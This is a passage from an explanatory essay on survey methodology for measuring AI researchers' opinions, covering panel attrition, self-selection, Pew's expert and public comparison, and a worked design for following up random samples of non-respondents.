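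These small averages hide larger individual changes. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. A repeated cross-section would have shown only the small net rise. Some of these changes are probably noise, since a person with a vague opinion may answer differently the second time without having changed their mind.

The panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The institute's definition required a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Quoting 2050 without the condition would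 be misleading, because a person who held both median expert views would give only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and would reach 50% some years later.

LEAP's 2050 doesn't continue a trend from the ESPAI's 2047 and 2042, because the LEAP question leaves out physical work, adds a limit on cost and depends on a vote by a panel with many economists. The later date is therefore not evidence that experts had become more sceptical by 2026.

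The wave's published highlights cover general benefit and harm but include no probability of extinction. Over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 42.0% of the public. The institute has mostly studied catastrophic risks in separate projects, but it plans to ask the panel some risk questions.

Even monthly questions can quickly become outdated. The institute asked panellists to forecast the length of the longest software tasks that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the wave opened. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

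### Votes mistaken for probabilities

An earlier LEAP result led to a dispute about what the panellists had predicted. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one as the closest match to reality. It first reported the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability that this scenario would happen.

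The average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say the world most closely resembled the rapid scenario. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its wording in November 2025.

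The size of the error depends on how well panellists would recognise rapid progress if it happened. Suppose 80% would choose the rapid scenario if it came true and 5% otherwise. An expected vote of 23% then implies a 24% chance of rapid progress. If those shares were 60% and 20%, the same expected vote would imply a 7.5% chance. The published answers can't show which of these is closer to what the experts believed.

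### People who leave and people who stay

Every panel loses members, which is called attrition. In Zhang and colleagues' panel, 49 of the original 352 people (14%) supplied two usable forecasts. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia, who tend to give earlier dates, made up 14% of those who responded again and 29% of those who didn't. The 49 had also given a slightly later date in 2016 than the whole group, 2062 instead of 2058. The team could make this comparison because it already had answers from the people who left, whereas organisers of a one-time survey have none from the people who decline.

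The LEAP highlights don't include a drop-out rate. Of the roughly 400 experts and superforecasters in the panel, 264 (about two-thirds) completed both the first and eighth waves. Some of the others may have skipped one of those waves without leaving the panel.

Comparing each remaining person's answers with their own earlier ones prevents attrition from creating a false change. But the estimate will still be wrong if people who change their minds are more or less likely to stay. Suppose that 100 members of a 1,000-person panel become worried about AI while the other 900 don't change. If half of the newly worried and 80% of the others stay, the organisers will find 50 changes among 770 people and report that 6.5% became worried, when the true figure is 10%.

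Repeated questioning can also change the people who remain, an effect called panel conditioning. A researcher who forecasts AI progress every month may start to read more about it and come to differ from colleagues who never joined. Others may remember an earlier answer and repeat it to appear consistent, which would make opinions look more stable than they are. LEAP's participants also explain their forecasts, and wrote 1.7 million words of reasons in the first three waves. The institute could measure the effect by recruiting new members at random from the same list of candidates before each wave and comparing their answers with those of long-standing members.

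The ESPAI also has this problem to some extent, as AI Impacts acknowledges that some people presumably remember taking it in an earlier year. If AI Impacts could link repeat respondents' answers across rounds without breaking its promise of anonymity, it would have a small panel within its repeated cross-section and could check directly whether the same people had moved their HLMI forecasts to earlier dates after 2022.

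### Which belief came first

Two beliefs can be correlated in a one-time survey for several reasons. Field found a link between familiarity with AI safety and concern about catastrophe. Knowledge may cause worry, worry may lead people to read about AI safety, or a third factor, such as having friends who work on safety, may cause both. Each of these explanations can produce the same answers in a one-time survey.

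Changes in the ESPAI averages can't show whether researchers who come to expect HLMI sooner also become more worried about it. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer while the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell. The researchers who brought their dates forward may still have become more worried while others became less so, or another development that year may have reassured researchers in general. A panel could show whether the same people shortened their timelines and raised their estimates of the risk.

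A panel can also show which change came first. Suppose 200 researchers start out unworried and half of them read widely about AI risk over the next year. At the end, 30 of the readers are worried, compared with 10 of the others. Existing worry can't have prompted the reading, because none of the 200 reported any at the start. But the readers chose to read, and whatever made them curious, perhaps a new colleague or a surprising result in their lab, might have worried them anyway. To rule that out, a team would have to assign the reading at random, as Field did, but to far more people than the 87 who finished his texts.

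## Probability samples of experts and what they would add

Random assignment doesn't make respondents typical of their profession. To get a typical group, a team would have to draw people at random from a defined list and get answers from nearly all of them. No survey of AI researchers appears to have done both.

The London team and the organisers of the 2022 ESPAI both invited random samples of authors, but most didn't reply. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes another random sample, from May 2024. The team drew 10,550 names from a list of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2022, and offered each the equivalent of $50. Of the 9,407 people whose invitations arrived, 582 (6.2%) answered at least the first question.

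High response rates have come from small groups with ties to the subject or the organisers. For example, Müller and Bostrom heard from 65% of the people they had met at conferences on artificial general intelligence. Surveys of published authors have had response rates of about 20% at best.

### AI experts beside a sample of the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, compares the answers of 1,013 AI experts with those of 5,410 US adults. Pew used a probability sample for one of the two groups. The public survey ran in August 2024 and the expert survey from August to October.

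Pew had no list of experts, so it collected the names of authors and speakers from 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024. These included NeurIPS and AAAI, but also business events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York and meetings on ethics, law and government. The group was therefore broader than AI researchers, though it excluded anyone living outside the United States. Pew identified 8,377 people, found email addresses for 7,933 and invited all of those instead of drawing a random sample. The results cover 1,013 experts, about 13% of those invited.

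Pew's first 600 invitations to experts produced very few completed questionnaires, and Pew paused until the academic year had begun. It then offered a $25 gift card to a random half of 400 people and, after seeing the results, extended the offer to everyone. It also rewrote the invitation to emphasize the topic more. The new wording was the opposite of AI Impacts' approach, and it may have increased both the response rate and self-selection.

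Pew Research Center left the experts' answers unweighted because nobody knows the make-up of the whole population of AI experts. In Pew's *Q&A* about the study, senior researcher Brian Kennedy answers "No" when asked whether the experts surveyed represent all AI experts, and says the results represent only those who responded. Pew still gives a margin of error of 3.1 points, which covers only chance variation.

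The public sample has an advantage because Pew recruited its panel from randomly chosen postal addresses and could weight the answers to match known population totals for education, race, party and other traits. The advantage doesn't come from a better response rate. Of the 5,961 panel members whom Pew selected, 91% took part, but the rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who had earlier declined to join the panel or had left it.

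Pew Research Center found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of adults. Self-selection alone is very unlikely to have produced this gap. If only 17% of the invited experts were optimistic, they would have had to be about six times as likely to respond as the others to make up 56% of respondents. If optimists were between 0.8 and 1.5 times as likely to respond, the range that seemed plausible for the 2023 ESPAI, their true share was between 46% and 61%.

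The same range makes Pew's findings of agreement between experts and the public less certain. On regulation, 56% of experts worried more that the US government would do too little than that it would go too far, as did about six in ten adults. But if experts with this worry were 1.5 times as likely to respond as other experts, only 46% of those invited held it, which is more than ten points below the share of adults.

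The experts' average also depends on the choice of conferences. Among the experts, 63% of men expected a positive effect, compared with 36% of women. Since the overall figure was 56%, women must have made up about a quarter of the respondents. If they had made up a tenth, roughly their share of the researchers invited to the 2023 ESPAI, the same opinions would have produced an overall figure of about 60%. Pew deliberately included meetings of under-represented groups at NeurIPS, which gave it enough women to compare with men but also meant that the overall average partly reflects whom it chose to seek out.

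Type of employer made a similar difference. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A single figure for "AI experts" on this question therefore depends on the mix of employers in the sample.

### Polls that researchers could check

Researchers have measured how much random recruitment improves the accuracy of surveys of the general public. In *Comparing the Accuracy of RDD Telephone Surveys and Internet Surveys* (2011), Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues had nine survey companies each give the same questionnaire to about 1,000 American adults in 2004 or 2005. They compared the answers about topics such as smoking, home ownership and passports with government records and large official surveys.

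Pew repeated the exercise in the summer of 2021 with about 30,000 adults and reported the results in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023). Companies recruit opt-in samples through advertisements, reward websites and similar sources.

| Study | Facts checked | Average error, probability samples | Average error, opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeager and colleagues, 2004–05 | 13, after weighting | 2.9 and 3.4 points | 4.5 to 6.6 points |
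| Pew Research Center, 2021 | 28, after weighting | 2.3 to 3.0 points | 5.0 to 6.4 points |

In both studies, every probability sample had a smaller average error than every opt-in sample. Weighting didn't close the gap, and in the earlier study it clearly improved only two of the seven opt-in samples.

Yeager and colleagues found that surveys with higher response rates tended to be less accurate. In their least accurate opt-in sample, 51% of the people invited responded, compared with 2% in one of the two most accurate opt-in samples. A response rate covers only the people on the invitation list, so when the list consists of volunteers, even a 100% rate would leave out everyone who never volunteered.

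Surveys of published authors fall between the two types, because their organisers choose the list but most people on it decline. The benchmark studies therefore can't show how many points to add to or subtract from the ESPAI's results.

One cause of error in opt-in samples probably matters less in surveys of AI researchers. Pew Research Center attributes much of the error to "bogus respondents", who make little effort to answer truthfully and usually say "yes". About 8% of adults in the opt-in samples answered "yes" to at least ten of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability panels. Researchers emailed because they published a conference paper may answer carelessly, but they are less likely to fill in questionnaires all day for rewards.

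Pew's result on voter turnout is more relevant to surveys of researchers. All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by eight or nine points, even though Pew had weighted them on voter registration and volunteering. Two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the true figure. People who take part in civic life also seem more willing to join a survey panel, so the randomly recruited panels did worst on voting. Similarly, researchers interested in the future of AI could be more willing to answer a survey about it, and so be overrepresented even if the survey invited researchers at random.

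The main obstacle to transferring these results is the lack of an official count of researchers' opinions, and later events won't provide one. If machines can do every task by 2047, we will know which researchers forecast well, but not what the non-respondents of 2023 believed.

### Random draws from professional lists

Surveys of other professions show what response rates are possible. *Registered nurses in Israel* drew 4,500 names at random from the health ministry's file of licensed nurses, wrote to all of them in advance, and then surveyed them by telephone between October 2008 and February 2009. The response rate was 72%; only 7% refused, and interviewers couldn't find another 13%.

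A complete list isn't enough to get a high response rate. *The Impact of Nurse Staffing and Education on 30‐Day Mortality Among Patients* uses a survey emailed to every licensed nurse in New York and Illinois, more than half a million people. The response rate was 18%. This survey and the Israeli one differed in country, period and subject as well as method, but the Israeli team had a sample small enough to telephone, which no team could do with half a million people.

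Sampling from an employer's list doesn't guarantee a high response rate either. For *AI Where It Matters* (2025), a team emailed a random sample of 8,000 software developers at Microsoft in July 2025, sent one reminder and offered a raffle for ten $50 gift cards. Just under 15% responded, the same rate as in the 2023 ESPAI. The team kept 860 of the 1,193 responses after removing unfinished and careless ones.

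### Following up the people who did not answer

In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a way to correct for non-response without pursuing every non-respondent. The survey team draws a random sample of the people who didn't answer and concentrates its effort on them. If everyone in this sample responds, they can represent the other non-respondents, because the team chose them at random.

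Herbert Smith's *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (2009) describes a double sample of American nurses. The first questionnaire went to about 100,000 nurses in California and 65,000 in Pennsylvania, with response rates of 27% and 39%. The team then drew 1,300 non-respondents at random, offered them money and sent them a shorter questionnaire, and 91% responded. Smith considers the shorter questionnaire a more important change than the money.

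The nurses in the follow-up differed from the first respondents in background but hardly at all in some of their opinions. In California, 10.6% of the follow-up group were men, compared with 6.0% of the first respondents, yet both groups gave their hospitals an average rating of 2.18 on a four-point scale. Other answers differed, with Pennsylvania nurses in the follow-up reporting slightly more burnout (3.37 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.24). Existing checks on non-response in surveys of AI researchers mostly compare careers and demographics. The nurses' results suggest that such comparisons are a poor guide to differences in opinion, whether or not they find a mismatch.

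Smith also shows that where the two groups held the same opinion, correcting the estimate with the small follow-up sample made it four or five times less precise than the estimate from the first survey alone. Without the follow-up, though, nobody could have known that the first survey was unbiased on those questions.

### A design for AI researchers

To apply this method to AI researchers, a team would first have to define the target population, for example as people who have spent at least half of their working time over the past year developing or studying AI methods. The team could then combine lists of authors with lists of staff at AI companies, remove duplicates so that nobody had two chances of selection, and ask a screening question to exclude people who didn't qualify.

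The survey team should also sample separately from different parts of the list, a method called stratification. Suppose that 3,000 of 165,000 researchers work at frontier companies. A simple random sample of 1,000 would include only about 18 of them, too few to describe that group. The team could instead draw 200 from these companies and 800 from elsewhere. In the overall result, each company researcher would then represent 15 people and each of the others about 200.

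The sample should be modest in size because the team has to try to get a response from everyone in it. In a hypothetical survey, the team draws 1,000 researchers, each with the same chance of selection, and asks them for the probability of an extremely bad outcome from AI.

1. After several reminders, 150 people have answered, and 58% of them give at least 5%. These are the response rate and the result of the 2023 ESPAI.
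2. The team draws 170 of the 850 non-respondents at random, or one in five, and pursues them by letter, telephone and personal contact.
3. All 170 answer, and 40% of them give at least 5%.
4. The first group represents 15% of the list and the second represents 85%, so the estimate is 0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 40% = 42.7%, or about 43%.

The first 150 answers alone would have suggested a majority, with a margin of error of eight points (50% to 66%). The example assumes that people who give at least 5% were nearly twice as likely as everyone else to answer the first invitation, which is stronger self-selection than seems likely for the real ESPAI.

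The combined estimate has a margin of error too. Following Smith's treatment, its variance is approximately

variance = *p* × *v*₁/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *v*₂/*m* + *p*(1 − *p*) × *d*²/*n*

where *n* is the number of people drawn, *p* the share who answer at first, *m* the number in the follow-up and *d* the difference between the two groups' results. For a group in which a share *q* holds the view, *v* is *q*(1 − *q*). In the example, the three terms are about 0.00004, 0.00102 and 0.000004. The margin of error is 6.4 points, so the estimate runs from 36% to 49%.

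Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the middle term, because 170 people represent 85% of the list. Sampling 10,000 researchers at the start but still following up only 170 would reduce the margin from 6.4 points to 6.3. Following up 340 of the original 850 would reduce it to 4.6. A team with extra money should therefore spend it on the follow-up rather than on more invitations.

The 320 answers in this example are about as informative as a perfectly random sample of 230. If Meng's ρ were 0.05, all the ESPAI's answers together would be about as informative as a perfectly random sample of 70.

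### If only some of them answer

The method's weak point is that the team has to persuade people who have already ignored it several times. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Tom Smith, 2006) describes two American household surveys that followed up random samples of non-respondents. Both got answers from only about 40% of those sampled.

In the AI example, each person in the follow-up represents five people on the list, or half a percentage point of the result. The table shows the results as fewer of the 170 answer, assuming that 40% of all 170 would give at least 5%. The lower limit is the result if none of those who didn't answer the follow-up would give at least 5%, and the upper limit is the result if all of them would. The limits don't include chance variation.

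| Answers from the 170 | Share of these giving at least 5% | Estimate | Limits | Weighted response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 40% | 43% | 43% | 100% |
| 155, as many as among the nurses | 40% | 43% | 40% to 47% | 92.5% |
| 68, as many as in the household surveys | 50% | 51% | 26% to 77% | 49% |
| 26, as few as at the first attempt | 58% | 58% | 16% to 88% | 28% |

In the third row, people who give at least 5% are 1.5 times as likely as the others to answer the follow-up. The estimate rises to 51%, which is still closer to the truth than the original 58%. In the last row, the follow-up attracts the same kind of people as the first invitation, so it doesn't correct the bias. A team that saw only the matching figures of 58% might wrongly conclude that its first sample was unbiased.

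The last column uses a formula from Tom Smith's paper that counts each follow-up answer once for every person it represents. For the third row, (150 + 5 × 68)/1,000 gives 49%. The General Social Survey, a long-running study of American adults, reached 70.4% by this method in 2004. After about ten weeks, its organisers randomly selected half of the 2,171 people they still hoped to interview and pursued that half for another ten weeks. The people who responded late were more likely to have full-time jobs, college degrees and high incomes. Busy, well-paid professionals may be similarly slow to answer surveys about AI.

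When opinions change quickly, a long follow-up makes early and late answers harder to compare, because news of a new model or an alarming incident could cause them to differ. The team could check for this by holding back a random tenth of its first invitations until the follow-up began, then comparing the answers from that group with the earlier ones.

The follow-up should also ask its main questions in the same wording and format as the first questionnaire. More people would probably answer a shorter form, but removing earlier questions could change the answers to those that remain. The team could measure that effect by giving the short form to a random subset of the first group. It could also contact people by telephone but have them answer on a private web page, since they might be less candid with an interviewer.

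If some people never answer, the team can weight the responses it does get using what it knows about everyone on the list. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a survey whose organisers had records of the field, publications, citations, career length and previous AI use of every scientist they contacted. They estimated how likely each type of scientist was to respond, separately for each field, and gave more weight to the types that seldom responded. Previous AI use is probably more closely related to opinions about AI than gender or country is. But testing whether such weighting is enough would require following up with non-respondents and getting answers from them.

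According to *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, following up a random subset of nonrespondents may also limit self-selection. Statistical agencies use this approach to save money too. Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024), in *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*, report that the Canadian Social Survey limited its telephone follow-up to a random part of the sample in two rounds.

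### Money and employers

Total payments to respondents need not be higher than in existing surveys. If the team in the example paid $50 to each of the first 150 people and $500 to each of the 170 in the follow-up, it would spend $92,500. AI Impacts describes spending about $100,000 to pay about 2,000 respondents $50 each. Staff time would be the larger extra expense. If the team spent three hours on each person in the follow-up, it would need 510 hours, about three months of one person's work.

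No survey has shown that $500 would persuade nearly every AI researcher to respond. It might appeal to a doctoral student but matter little to a senior engineer at a frontier company, who may also need permission to accept it. If late answers earn larger payments, people could also learn to ignore the first invitation next time, which is a serious drawback for a survey that runs every year or two.

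AI Impacts has suggested a version that avoids this problem, which is to pay some respondents much more than $50 and estimate the effect. Suppose the organisers offered $500 to a random group from the start. Their response rate rose to 40%, and 50% of those who answered gave at least 5%, compared with 58% of the 15% who answered for $50. The people who responded only because of the extra money would then have a share of

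(0.40 × 50% − 0.15 × 58%) / (0.40 − 0.15) = 45%

This assumes that everyone who would answer for $50 would also answer for $500, and that the larger payment doesn't change what people say. The result would be direct evidence about people who normally decline, though not about the 60% who declined even $500.

Employers are harder to persuade to cooperate than individual researchers. AI companies don't publish complete staff lists, and a company that expected embarrassing answers could refuse to supply one. The team behind the nurse survey in California and Pennsylvania considered selecting hospitals first and then nurses within them, but feared that some hospitals would refuse for reasons connected with their working conditions, so it wrote directly to nurses and asked them where they worked.

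A survey of AI researchers could do the same, using author affiliations and professional profiles to list company staff. That list would miss people who keep no public profile, perhaps including some who work on the most secret projects. A list from the employer would be more complete, but staff might answer less candidly if they knew their company had supplied their names. The survey team could instead ask companies only how many researchers they employ in each broad type of job. It could then weight the answers to those totals without any company learning which of its staff had taken part.
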